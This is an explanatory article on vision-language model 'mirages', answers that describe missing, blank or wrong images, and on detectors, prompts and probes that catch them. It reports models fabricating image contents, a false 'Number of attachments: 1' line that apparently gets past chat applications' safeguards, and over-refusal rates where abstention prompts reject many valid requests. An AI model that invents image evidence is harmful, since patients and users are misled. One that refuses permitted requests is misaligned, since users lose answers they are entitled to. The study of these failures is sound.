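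Spectral flatness measures how evenly the image's power is spread over coarse and fine detail. The usual formula divides the geometric mean of the powers at all spatial frequencies by their arithmetic mean. Four equal powers give 1, the value for ideal noise, while powers of 100, 1, 1 and 1 give 3.16 ÷ 25.75, or about 0.12. Most real pictures have low values because most of their power is in coarse shapes.

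On the benchmark, a rule using only the first two statistics agrees with 99.85% of the gate's decisions. It flags any image with a standard deviation of 10.78 or less or a coefficient of variation of 0.07 or less.

The gate caught all 4,751 blank images and wrongly flagged 120 of the 14,253 real ones (0.84%). Forty of those 120 were paired with the right question, so the gate refused 40 of the 4,751 valid requests. The wrongly flagged images were mostly low-contrast, including 52 microscope images from MicroVQA and 24 scanned documents. The gate flagged 3.5% of MicroVQA's real images. Some of these may be nearly empty because they show a valid negative result, such as a gel with no bands or a dark fluorescence image.

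Every blank image in the test was completely black, so any threshold above zero would have produced the same perfect detection rate. Although Miah and colleagues call the category "blank/noise", the test included no random noise, so it doesn't show whether the gate can detect noise. That may depend on the patch size. For Gaussian noise, the expected coefficient of variation is about 0.04 with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which is below the threshold, but about 0.09 with patches of 16 by 16, which is above it.

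Real blank images can also contain labels. If labels such as a patient's name and a side marker make 1% of the pixels in a black frame white, the standard deviation is about 25 and the frame would probably pass the simple rule. Blurred or badly exposed pictures need other quality checks, such as those used in retinal screening.

False flags also make up a larger share of all flags when blank images are rare. If 100 of 10,000 requests contain a black frame, the gate would flag all 100, but at the benchmark's false-flag rate it would also flag about 83 real images. A message asking the user to check the file would therefore be safer than one stating that the image is blank.

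For questions with several images or a video, Miah and colleagues computed the statistics only on the first image or sampled frame. Their check would therefore miss a blank second image, and it might reject a video that fades in from black. Checking every image would add little time, since the statistics took 14.7 milliseconds in their timing test, compared with 2,675 for the VLM.

### Replacing an absent image with zeros

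The gate cannot measure a missing image, so Miah and colleagues propose substituting an array of zeros of the expected size. This array represents a uniformly black image, so its standard deviation and coefficient of variation are both zero and the gate triggers a refusal. They write the operation as adding zeros to every input, which leaves real images unchanged.

This route is a proposal. The benchmark contains no requests without an image, so its results show that the gate catches black frames, but not that a working application would reliably insert a black frame when an upload fails. The software would have to notice that the image is missing before inserting the frame, and at that point it could simply return an error.

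The substitute is practical because a single refusal path handles both cases, but it hides the cause of the refusal. The system's standard refusal, "I cannot answer based on the given image", wrongly implies that an image arrived. An application that substituted zeros for every request without an image would also refuse ordinary text questions. If a fault let the black frame past the gate, the model might well answer as if the frame were a real scan.

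### A fracture question with no attachment

Suppose a user asks "Is there a fracture in this X-ray?" in an application that requires one image, but the request contains none. The checks should give these results:

| Check | Result | What to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Count | One image expected, none present | `image_missing`, with both numbers |
| Download and decode | No file to open | `not_run` |
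| Size and checksum | No file to compare | `not_run`, plus the sender's record if there is one |
| Identity | No header to compare with the order | `not_run`, plus the order number |
| Pixel gate | No pixels, or a standard deviation of 0 if the software substitutes zeros | `image_missing`, even if zeros triggered the gate |

In code, a check that never ran can easily be mistaken for one that passed. A program that checks whether every image in a list is valid will usually return "true" for an empty list. The program therefore has to count the images first and stop the request if there are none, before it runs the other checks.

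If the sender's record shows no upload, the user probably forgot to attach the image and can add it. If it shows a completed upload, the application lost the file and should try to retrieve it before asking the user to send it again.

When several agents share the work, each must also pass the error on. For example, one agent might fetch the X-ray, a second interpret it and a third write the report. If the first forwards only the question, the second receives an ordinary text request and may invent a scan. If the second passes on "no fracture findings available", the third may change it to "no fracture". A separate status field would be safer. It should give the error code, the expected and received numbers of images, the order number and a statement that no interpretation took place. Each program should read the field and, if it reports an error, stop before calling its own model. This is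 a design suggestion, and nobody appears to have measured how many mirages it would prevent.

Now suppose the user responds by attaching last year's X-ray of the same wrist. The image count is right, the file decodes, the checksum matches and the pixels vary normally. Only the accession number shows the mistake, and a general chat application has no order to compare it with. In the benchmark that Miah and colleagues built, wrong images also make up most of the invalid inputs that their pixel gate misses. A system that used only that gate and answered everything else would let through 9,422 of the 14,253 invalid inputs, or 66%. Comparing the picture with the question could stop many of those, but probably not the old X-ray.

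## Testing whether the image fits the question

A receipt sent instead of a chest X-ray would pass a check of its pixels, but software can detect the mismatch by comparing the image with the question. One tool for this is a contrastive encoder, a pair of neural networks that turn images and text into vectors (lists of numbers) in a shared space. A low similarity between the image's vector and the question's vector suggests that the image does not fit.

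### How CLIP compares images and text

The best-known contrastive encoder is CLIP, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce vectors of the same length, and software compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

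cos(v, t) = (v · t) ÷ (|v| × |t|)

Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

During training, CLIP processes a batch of N image–text pairs at once. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, this gives an N × N table of similarities, and training raises those of the matched pairs and lowers the rest. The loss, which *CLIP with Quality Captions* (2024) writes out, treats each image as a multiple-choice question about which text belongs to it. The probability of the right text is

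p = exp(cos(v, t) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(cos(v, t′) ÷ τ)

The sum covers all N texts t′ in the batch, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probability. If the right text has a similarity of 0.30, three wrong ones have 0.10 each, and τ is 0.1, the probability is 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 3 × 2.7), or about 71%. Training pushes it towards 100%. The other half of the loss does the same for each text and the N images.

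After this training, the vector for a question about the total on a receipt should be closer to the vectors for receipt images than to those for X-rays. But the loss depends only on the differences between similarities. Adding 0.1 to all four similarities in the example leaves the probability at 71%, so no particular value means "match", and a developer has to find a threshold by experiment. Matching pairs can also score far below 1. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that CLIP has a modality gap, where image vectors and text vectors stay in somewhat separate regions of the space.

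Most of the wrong texts in a large mixed batch are also easy to rule out. The alternatives to an X-ray's caption may describe dogs, cars and kitchens, so CLIP can often pick the right one just by recognising that the picture is an X-ray. As a result, it gets much less training in telling one X-ray from another.

### How TC-LIA scores an image

A single similarity for the whole image may miss a small detail, such as one line in a scanned document. Miah and colleagues therefore developed TC-LIA (Text-Conditioned Layer-wise Internal Alignment), which also compares the question with separate parts of the image. It uses an open version of CLIP called ViT-H/14, whose image encoder has 32 layers. After the pixel gate has removed blank images, the software takes these steps:

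1. It encodes the question as a text vector.
2. At each of the 32 layers, it takes the patch tokens and converts them to the shared space with the projection that CLIP normally applies after the last layer.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between every patch and the question and averages the ten highest values. This gives one number per layer.
4. It averages the numbers for the last 16 layers (the late score), subtracts the average for the first 16 (the gain), and fits a straight line through all 32 (the slope).
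5. It computes CLIP's ordinary similarity between the whole image and the question (the final similarity).
6. It adds 50% of the final similarity, 25% of the late score, 15% of the gain and 10% of the slope.

The projection in step 2 is approximate because CLIP learned it only for the output of the last layer, but it still gives a usable signal. On five of the domains, average similarity in the early layers was about 0.11 to 0.12 for right and wrong images alike. In the later layers, it rose to about 0.20 for right images and stayed between 0.12 and 0.14 for wrong ones. The gain is meant to cancel any similarity that is the same in every layer, such as a general resemblance between medical questions and medical images.

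The values below are invented to show the calculation, with the slope measured per layer.

| Quantity | Weight | Right image | Contribution | Wrong image | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final similarity | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.1400 | 0.14 | 0.0700 |
| Late score | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.0425 | 0.13 | 0.0325 |
| Gain | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| Slope | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
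| **Total score** | | | **0.1903** | | **0.1041** |

With an invented threshold of 0.15, the system would accept the right image and refuse the wrong one. The final similarity accounts for 81% of the difference between the two totals, although its weight is only 50%, because the other quantities differ less between the two images. The slope contributes almost nothing. The real system uses different thresholds depending on whether CLIP classifies the image as medical, natural or mixed.

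Miah and colleagues also built an ensemble. It feeds the TC-LIA numbers, the pixel statistics, the image type and the VLM's classification of the image into a trained classifier, usually a random forest (a vote among many decision trees). The VLM has to classify the image and draft an answer before the ensemble can decide whether to release that answer. TC-LIA alone can refuse without calling the VLM, and its pass through CLIP took 159 milliseconds in their timing test, a small fraction of the time the VLM needed.

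### The valid requests it refuses

The benchmark has 19,004 records from ten domains, split equally among the four input conditions. Miah and colleagues trained the ensemble's classifier on 4,000 of them and tested it on the other 15,004, with 14 VLMs. They measured three-class accuracy, the share of records a system correctly labels as related, unrelated or blank. TC-LIA alone reached 83.5%, with a mirage rate of 7.5%. The ensemble reached 84.5 to 88.4%, with mirage rates of 5.9 to 7.2%.

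These figures look better than they are because only a quarter of the records are valid. A system that labelled every black image as blank and everything else as unrelated would score about 75% and have a mirage rate of zero, but it would refuse every valid request. The headline figures leave out such false abstentions. An appendix gives them for the ensemble, and those for TC-LIA alone can be calculated from its accuracy and mirage rate.

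TC-LIA alone mislabels 16.5% of records. Wrong images that it accepts account for 7.5 percentage points, and real but wrong images that the pixel gate classifies as blank account for about 0.4. The remaining 8.6 points must be valid requests that the system refused. Valid requests are 25% of the records, so it refused about 34% of them (8.6 ÷ 25).

| System | Three-class accuracy | Mirage rate | Valid requests refused |
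|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | About 75% | 0% | 100% |
| TC-LIA alone | 83.5% | 7.5% | About 34% (calculated) |
| Ensemble with BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | 84.5% | 6.0% | 36.5% |
| Ensemble with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 6.8% | 26.8% |
| Ensemble with Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.2% | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Ensemble with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.4% | 6.4% | 19.3% |

The choice of VLM hardly affects the mirage rate, but false abstentions fall by nearly half from the weakest model to the strongest. Adding a capable VLM's own classification therefore helps mainly by letting through valid requests that CLIP would reject. With BLIP2, an older and smaller model, the ensemble refused slightly more valid requests than TC-LIA did alone.

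Even the best of these rates would be hard to accept in ordinary use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests have a blank or wrong image, in the same proportions as in the benchmark. The ensemble with Qwen2.5-VL-72B would stop about 91 of them, but it would also refuse about 1,900 of the 9,900 valid requests, so roughly 95% of its refusals would be mistakes. An operator could loosen the threshold to refuse fewer valid requests, but more wrong images would get through. The paper describes a stricter option that releases answers only for the 80% of non-blank requests in which the classifier is most confident. Across four VLMs, this cut the share of mirages among released answers from 24–28% to 13–17%, but it also reduced the share of valid requests answered from 64–81% to 50–63%.

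Miah and colleagues also report a smaller test with five domains and one wrong image per question instead of two. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the ensemble reached 94.7% accuracy and a 3.0% mirage rate on this test, compared with 86.8% and 7.2% on the larger benchmark. The larger benchmark is a better guide because it deliberately includes wrong images from the same domain as the question.

### How much the layers add

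The measurements from separate layers make TC-LIA new, but they contribute little. When Miah and colleagues tested each signal on right and wrong images, excluding black images, the final similarity had an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.750 for the late score, 0.734 for the slope and 0.725 for the gain. The combined score, which includes the final similarity, had an AUROC of 0.814, slightly worse than the final similarity alone.

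The layers did not help the ensemble much either. With GPT-5.4, removing the late score, gain, slope and combined score while keeping the final similarity lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and AUROC by 0.002. The largest drop in AUROC among the five VLMs tested this way was 0.010. The exact weights also matter little, since weights learned from the training data changed AUROC by at most 0.022 in any domain. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that the layers contribute little to the ensemble and consider them most useful in the version without a trained classifier.

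Their theory does not make the case much stronger. It considers a threshold halfway between the average late scores of right and wrong images, and it shows that the error rate for each group is at most

exp(−Δ² ÷ 8σ²)

where Δ is the difference between the two averages and σ measures the spread within each group. The measured difference was about 1.05 standard deviations, which gives a limit of roughly 87%. That is a very weak guarantee, since tossing a coin would be wrong only half the time. If both groups followed bell curves with equal spread, the actual error rate would be about 30%.

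Before TC-LIA, the researchers tried saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network. When a question about a rocket launch was paired with a chest X-ray, the map highlighted structural edges in the X-ray. A saliency map always highlights something, whether or not the image is relevant to the question. Across 27 test inputs, the maps had an AUROC of 0.543, barely above chance, but a test this small gives only a rough estimate.

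### SigLIP with a blank gate

A newer encoder, SigLIP, did better with a single similarity than TC-LIA. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) replaced CLIP's multiple-choice training with a separate yes/no decision for every image-text pair. SigLIP multiplies a pair's similarity by a learned scale, adds a learned constant, and uses a sigmoid function to turn the result into a probability that the image and text belong together. This calculation doesn't use the other pairs in the batch, so the loss gives each similarity a more absolute meaning than CLIP's does.

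Miah and colleagues combined SigLIP's final similarity with their pixel gate and got an AUROC of 0.908 on the full benchmark, compared with 0.880 for TC-LIA with the same gate. The black images raise both figures, because they make up a third of the invalid inputs and the gate always catches them. Without the black images, SigLIP's final similarity had an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.838 for CLIP's. The yes/no training may explain SigLIP's advantage, but the two encoders also differ in design and training data.

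Replacing the TC-LIA numbers in the ensemble with SigLIP's similarity barely changed accuracy (87.35% against 87.28% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B). The mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 6.8%, but most of that increase came from using a different classifier. When both versions used a random forest, it rose only to 6.2%. Miah and colleagues kept CLIP for this reason. SigLIP seems the better starting point for a developer who wants a simple gate in front of the VLM, because it needs only one number and no access to the encoder's inner layers. The number of valid requests such a gate would refuse depends on the threshold and can't be read from the AUROC, so it needs to be measured on the application's own images.

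### CLIP-UP

The VLM itself can also use a comparison of the image and question to decide whether to answer. *CLIP-UP* (Vardi, Nir and Shamir, 2025) fed this comparison to the VLM as an extra input and trained it to reply "I cannot answer" when the question was flawed.

For an open-ended question, the method multiplies each number in the image vector by the corresponding number in the question vector. It keeps the products separate because adding them up to get the ordinary similarity would lose information. A small trained layer converts the products into one additional token for the language model, and the VLM's original weights stay unchanged. For a multiple-choice question, the method joins the question to each option and compares each combination with the image. If none fits, the question is probably unanswerable.

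The main test, MM-UPD, contains questions with no correct option, questions with irrelevant options and questions that do not fit the image. Only the last kind resembles giving the model the wrong image, so the average over all three measures mirage detection only indirectly. With CLIP-UP, InternVL3-8B withheld an answer to an average of 91% of the flawed questions, compared with none in its original form. Its accuracy on sound questions fell from 89% to 84%.

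The original form is an unfair baseline because its prompt required the model to answer with the letter of an option. With a different prompt that allowed it to withhold an answer, the same model withheld one for 80% of the flawed questions and answered 86% of the sound ones correctly. Compared with that prompt, CLIP-UP increased the share of flawed questions left unanswered by about 11 percentage points and reduced accuracy on sound questions by about two. Accuracy fell much further, from 68% to 40%, when an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered open-ended sound questions. A variant that also fine-tunes the VLM reached 58% accuracy there but withheld fewer answers.

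Vardi and colleagues also tested what the extra token needs to contain. They measured how often LLaVA-1.5-7B both answered a sound multiple-choice question correctly and withheld an answer to its flawed counterpart. The rate was 51.2% with Structure-CLIP, a variant of CLIP trained to separate sentences that have similar structures but different meanings. Ordinary CLIP reached 39.0%, less than the 45.3% reached with a learned token that was identical for every input and so carried no information about the image. The researchers suspect that the fixed token leads the VLM to use information it already has about the mismatch.

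Miah and colleagues ran CLIP-UP on their own benchmark, where it had an AUROC of 0.782 on non-blank images, compared with 0.825 for the TC-LIA score on the same records. They list a CLIP pass as its only requirement, so they apparently tested it without the VLM that the method is designed to inform. The result is a fair comparison of the CLIP signals but gives little evidence of how well the complete method works.

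### Wrong images of the right kind

All of these signals detect out-of-domain wrong images much better than in-domain ones. The table gives the AUROCs Miah and colleagues measured for each kind, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the ensemble.

| Signal | In-domain wrong image | Out-of-domain wrong image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-UP | 0.693 | 0.872 |
| TC-LIA with blank gate | 0.740 | 0.905 |
| SigLIP with blank gate | 0.790 | 0.938 |
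| Full ensemble | 0.876 | 0.961 |

On the test set, the ensemble accepted 752 of 3,751 in-domain wrong images (20.0%) and 147 of 3,751 out-of-domain ones (3.9%). The accepted in-domain images had an average final similarity of 0.270, compared with 0.149 for the rejected ones, so they did resemble what the question described.

A question often describes a kind of picture rather than a particular one. "Does this chest X-ray show a collapsed lung?" fits every chest X-ray about equally well. Ahmed and colleagues call this problem a shared domain prior: two images both have the general features the question leads one to expect, and only evidence specific to the individual image can tell them apart.

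TC-LIA's AUROC for in-domain wrong images was between 0.816 and 0.951 in seven of the ten domains, but only 0.497 to 0.626 in the three that consist of chest X-rays or pathology images. Miah and colleagues attribute the difference to visual variety, since X-rays look much more alike than infographics do. The wording of the questions probably matters too, because a question about an infographic tends to name its subject. In the three difficult domains, the patch similarity of wrong images rose in the later layers about as much as that of right ones, and sometimes more, so the gain cannot cancel a general resemblance that grows from layer to layer.

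These results also suggest caution about using the ensemble in a new field. When Miah and colleagues trained it on nine domains and tested it on the tenth, using GPT-5.4, accuracy ranged from 73.4 to 95.5%. The same three medical domains had the lowest scores, between 73.4 and 77.1%, which is about what a system would get by refusing every question.

Some apparent errors may be correct judgments of relevance, since another patient's X-ray can fit the question just as well. Ahmed and colleagues audited 3,000 in-domain pairs from their training data and found only two in which the wrong image plausibly showed what the question was about. That seems low, given how often their annotators disagreed about such cases.

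### Why a relevant image can still get a wrong answer

If the doctor's request includes the right X-ray, the request should pass the gate, but the model may still misread the X-ray. TC-LIA computes its score from the image and the question before the model answers, so the score is the same whether the model then reports a fracture or rules one out. Miah and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

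A relevant image may also lack the necessary detail. For example, a front view of a wrist doesn't show a fracture that is visible only from the side, and a scanned invoice doesn't show the total if the last line is too blurred to read. The system should decline or ask for a better image in both cases, but a high similarity score between the image and the question would let the request through.

A high CLIP score also doesn't show that the VLM will use the image. CLIP runs separately, so its similarity score doesn't measure how the VLM reaches its answer. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about half of the valid questions incorrectly, and even a perfect gate would have let those answers through.

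## Asking the model whether it has the image

A developer can add an instruction to the VLM's prompt instead of running a separate detector. The instruction might be to base the answer on the visual evidence, answer directly, abstain if the image does not support the question, or classify the input before answering. Benchmark tests often use the first two to improve accuracy or keep answers short, but these instructions also affect how often a model produces mirages.

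Ahmed and colleagues tried all four on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They paired each of 500 questions with the right image and with three invalid ones (a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain). The mirage rates below are shares of the 1,500 invalid inputs, and the other two columns are shares of the 500 valid ones. They tested the first two instructions only on invalid inputs.

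| Instruction | Mirage rate | Valid questions refused | Valid questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| Use the visual evidence | 31.2% | – | – |
| Answer directly | 89.9% | – | – |
| Abstain if unsupported | 7.0% | 38.0% | 41.0% |
| Classify support first | 0.8% | 71.4% | 24.2% |

### Direct answers

The direct-answer instruction was to give only the option letter if the question had options, and not to explain. With this instruction, the mirage rate rose from 72.4% to 99.8% on blank images, from 37.2% to 85.2% on in-domain wrong images, and from 24.6% to 84.8% on out-of-domain ones.

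The increase was largest for out-of-domain images, probably because the model had often described what those images really showed, which it can't do in a reply of "B". Requiring an option letter also kept InternVL3-8B from withholding answers in the CLIP-UP tests by Vardi and colleagues. A developer who needs short answers should therefore permit a short reply for a missing or unsuitable image.

The instruction had much less effect on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Ahmed and colleagues had trained to decline invalid inputs. The model's mirage rate rose from 13.9% to 15.6%, and the whole increase came from blank images.

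### The "visual evidence" instruction

Asadi and colleagues repeated Phantom-0, their test with no images, after adding an instruction that ended "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." The instruction raised the mirage rate in nearly every model, and most models then answered confidently 90 to 100% of the time.

The same wording had the opposite effect in the test by Ahmed and colleagues, lowering the rate for all three kinds of invalid image. The two studies used different models and judges, but the main reason may be that Ahmed and colleagues always supplied an image, even if it was black or wrong. The instruction could then direct the model to something it could describe, and the judge did not count an accurate description of a wrong image as a mirage. Phantom-0 supplied no image, so the phrase "visual evidence in the data" falsely implied that one existed.

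Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by giving the same models the instruction with a black image and with no image.

### False statements about attachments

Asadi and colleagues also put "Number of attachments: 1" before each Phantom-0 question, again without sending an image. Mirage rates rose sharply in the APIs and reached similar levels in the companies' chat applications, which had lower rates than the APIs without the added line. The researchers infer that the line disables the applications' suspected safeguards, though they did not observe these directly.

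It is debatable whether this is the same failure as inventing an image unprompted. The user's false statement has misled the model, and it may be reasonable for the model to treat the attachment as real. But that doesn't justify describing it. Someone told that a letter contained a photograph may believe it and still not know what the photograph showed. A good reply would be that the message mentions an attachment but no image is visible.

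The two cases also overlap, because an ordinary question about "this chest X-ray" already implies that there is one. Stating that an image is attached only makes the false premise more explicit. Inventing image details therefore seems to be the same failure in both cases, made more likely by the false statement.

Researchers could test whether the models believe the false statement or merely go along with it by asking only how many images arrived, both with and without the statement. A model that answered "none" but described an X-ray when asked about a fracture would be going along with a premise it could have rejected.

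### The cost of permission to abstain

The abstention instruction worked well on invalid inputs, but it also made Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuse 190 of the 500 valid questions, up from 8 without it. If one request in a hundred were invalid, with the same mix of invalid inputs as in the test, the instruction would cause about 95 additional refusals of valid questions for every mirage it prevented.

Those refusals were more common on questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong. Among the valid questions it still answered, the model got 66% right with the abstention instruction, up from 56% without it, and 85% when it classified support first. But it also lost 71 correct answers out of 276 with the instruction, and 155 when it classified first.

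A SigLIP gate did slightly better than the abstention instruction on both kinds of error. With a threshold that Ahmed and colleagues had set on separate data, it had a mirage rate of 6.0% and refused 25.8% of valid questions. It kept slightly fewer correct answers (38.4% versus 41.0%), which suggests that a larger share of its refusals were for questions the model would have answered correctly.

Small changes in wording also affect whether the model answers or declines. In another test, an instruction placed before the question changed the unmodified model's decision on about 20% of inputs. A developer should therefore measure mirages and false abstentions again after any edit to the prompt, even one unrelated to missing images.

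### Classification by stronger models

Miah and colleagues gave 14 VLMs a structured prompt that requested an answer and a label marking the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank. An application can then release the answer only if the label is "related". It should enforce this rule in code, because a model can label an image unrelated or blank and still answer.

The mirage rate here is the number of invalid inputs that the model labelled as related, again divided by the total number of records. The table below also gives it as a share of the invalid inputs.

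As with TC-LIA, the published accuracy gives an upper bound on false abstentions. Claude Opus 4.8 was wrong on 12.2% of records, and accepted invalid inputs account for 11.5 percentage points of that. The remaining 0.7 points include any valid requests it refused, so it refused at most about 3% of valid requests (0.7 ÷ 25). The last column applies the same calculation to the other models.

| Model | Accuracy | Mirage rate (all records) | Invalid inputs accepted | Valid requests refused, at most |
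|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.7% | 9.9% | 13.2% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.8% | 11.5% | 15.3% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.3% | 12.1% | 16.1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.1% | 7.2% | 9.6% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 17.7% | 23.6% | 2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 47.7% | 8.9% | 11.9% | 100% |
| Gemma3-4B | 34.7% | 60.7% | 80.9% | 18% |
| BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | 25.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 0% |

The method failed for several weaker models. BLIP2 accepted every input, and Gemma3-4B accepted most of the invalid ones. Phi-3.5-Vision had a low mirage rate only because it labelled nearly every input as unrelated.

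Structured prompting is more attractive for the strongest models than Miah and colleagues suggest, because these models rarely refuse valid requests when prompted this way. Miah and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable as a general solution and recommend their ensemble. With Claude Opus 4.8, the ensemble reduces the share of invalid inputs accepted from 15.3% to 8.3%, but it raises the share of valid requests refused from at most about 3% to 20.6%. Unless invalid inputs are common or especially dangerous, most applications using a model this strong would probably do better with structured prompting alone.

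The improvement over ordinary prompting is harder to measure. Claude's mirage rate fell from 57.3% to 11.5% of all records, but part of the fall may come from a difference in scoring. The first figure is based on a judge's reading of free-form answers, and the second on the model's own labels.

With this prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 9.6% of invalid inputs and refused at most 31% of valid ones. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, where it answered a separate question about support before the main question, it accepted 0.8% of invalid inputs and refused 71.4% of valid ones. The scoring also differed, but a gap this large suggests that the separate question made the model much stricter.

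For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, self-classification detected in-domain wrong images about as well as image–question similarity, with an AUROC of 0.760 compared with 0.740 for TC-LIA with its blank gate. It did worse on out-of-domain images, scoring 0.840 compared with 0.905. A model can apparently miss an obvious mismatch that a simpler comparison would catch.

The three labels do not include "missing", so a developer who relies on self-classification still has to count the images in code.

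### Predicting what a missing input would change

A model might have a valid image and still lack evidence it needs, such as a second view of a wrist. It would then have to judge how much the missing evidence matters. Javadov and colleagues tested this by withholding inputs.

They counted a predicted change when a model's first answer differed from the answer it predicted it would give with both inputs. They counted an actual change when its first answer differed from the answer it gave in a separate run with both inputs.

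The film task covered 300 films. Two mathematical tasks, on function parity and the maximum flow through a network, presented the same information once as text and once as an image. The fourth task had 55 driving questions about six camera views, and the researchers split the views into two sets of three. Ten models, four tasks and two choices of which input to withhold gave 80 combinations. The table shows medians over the 20 combinations for each task.

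| Task | Predicted change | Actual change | Inputs called insufficient | Changes among inputs called insufficient | Changes the model had flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 9.6% | 70.1% | 11.6% | 77.6% | 13.9% |
| Function parity | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 29.4% | 0.0% |
| Maximum flow | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Driving | 1.8% | 28.7% | 16.5% | 100% | 58.6% |

Actual change exceeded predicted change in 78 of the 80 combinations. In the other two, restoring the input changed no answers.

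Nothing was missing from the mathematical tasks, so they are weak evidence that models misjudge missing information. A model was right to call one version sufficient, and its answer changed only because it read the two versions differently. The film and driving tasks are more relevant to missing images.

Javadov and colleagues describe models' claims that an input is insufficient as precise but too rare. That fits the driving task, where the answer usually changed after such a claim but changed for only 28.7% of questions overall. However, the median model made only about nine such claims across the 55 questions. The film result is much less impressive because answers changed for 70.1% of inputs overall. A model that called inputs insufficient at random would therefore have been right about 70% of the time, not far below the observed 77.6%.

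The film task also counts adding or dropping a single genre as a change. When the researchers treated sets of genres with at least 75% overlap as the same, the median actual change was still 62.9%. The prompt doesn't explain the gap between predicted and actual change either. Asking for a self-report changed some answers by itself, but when the researchers used the same kind of prompt for both runs, the median actual change was 71.0% or 60.6%, depending on the prompt, compared with a predicted 8.8%.

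Models that had received both inputs also overestimated how often one alone would have led to their answer. In the film task, they reported that neither input alone would have done so in 14.3% of cases, but the true figure was 38.0%. They did better at locating evidence in the driving task, where annotators had marked which cameras supported each answer. When a model's report pointed to one set of cameras, it was the marked set 97.3% of the time.

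The main experiments ran without extended reasoning. Adding it for two small Gemma 4 models shifted the gap between predicted and actual change by a median of only 0.2 percentage points. Larger models might benefit more, but the study did not test this. For now, a model's claim that its evidence is insufficient can justify asking for more, but a claim that it is sufficient is weak grounds for releasing an answer. In the median film combination, 86% of answers that later changed had come with a claim of sufficiency.

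## Reading missing evidence from the model's activations

A model may describe an image it never received even though its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a request, contain signs that the image is missing. Researchers look for these signs with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. A probe could therefore detect a missing image even when the model's answer gives no sign of it.

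### How a linear probe works

At every layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. Building a probe takes four steps:

1. **Collect activations.** The researcher runs the model on many requests and saves the list from one layer and one token. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because by then the model has processed both the image and the question.
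2. **Label the examples.** Each list gets a label, such as 1 for a wrong image and 0 for the right one.
3. **Fit a classifier.** A linear probe learns one weight for each number, plus a constant.
4. **Set a threshold.** On separate examples, the researcher chooses the score above which the system will decline.

The most common linear probe is logistic regression, which computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

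Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b the constant and σ the sigmoid function, which SigLIP also uses. Suppose h has only two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is −0.5. Activations of (1.2, 0.4) give a sum of 1.5 and a probability of 82%, while (0.3, 0.8) give −0.7 and 33%. With a threshold of 50%, the system would decline the first request and answer the second.

### Probing before the model answers

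In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict hallucinations before the model produced any text. They ran eight open VLMs on 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, and a language model labeled each answer by whether it contained a hallucination. The probes were small three-layer neural networks, so they could also pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss.

The researchers compared activations from the vision encoder, the last image token inside the language model, and the last token of the question. The last question token usually worked best, with an AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.93 in seven of the eight models. In the eighth, FastVLM-7B, it reached only 0.61, while the last image token reached 0.70. The best place in one model may therefore not be the best in another.

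These probes predict many kinds of wrong answers, including arithmetic errors and failures on optical illusions. The training and test questions also came from the same six benchmarks, so a probe could score well partly by recognising the types of question that tend to cause hallucinations.

Miah and colleagues tested a similar probe on a task closer to mirages. They trained it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to distinguish right images from wrong ones, leaving out black images. At its best layer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.825 for the TC-LIA score on the same records. At layer 7, which they had not tuned, its AUROC was 0.813, slightly below TC-LIA's.

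If the scores for right and wrong images followed bell curves of equal spread, a threshold that rejected 90% of the wrong images would also reject about 29% of valid requests at the best layer and about 51% at layer 7. Wrong images from the same domain were again harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.753 at layer 7, compared with 0.873 for images from another domain.

A probe adds little computation, since the model processes the prompt anyway, and it can stop a request before the model writes anything. But it requires access to the model's weights, so only the developers of closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 can use one on them. A new probe must also be trained for each model, whereas an external encoder such as CLIP can be used with any model.

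### How Mirage Probes labels its examples

*Mirage Probes* addresses a harder case, in which the right image is present but the model may be answering from the text. The researchers labelled each reply by comparing it with the model's reply to the same question without the image:

- If both replies gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word vectors), the reply with the image counted as mirage-like.
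- If the reply without the image expressed uncertainty about the missing image or said that answering was impossible, the reply with the image counted as non-mirage-like.
- If the model invented an image in the run without one but its two replies differed, the researchers called the example ambiguous and left it out.

The labels can be wrong. Suppose a model correctly reports clear lungs from an X-ray. If it also guesses "clear lungs" in similar words without the X-ray, the rule labels the correct reading as mirage-like.

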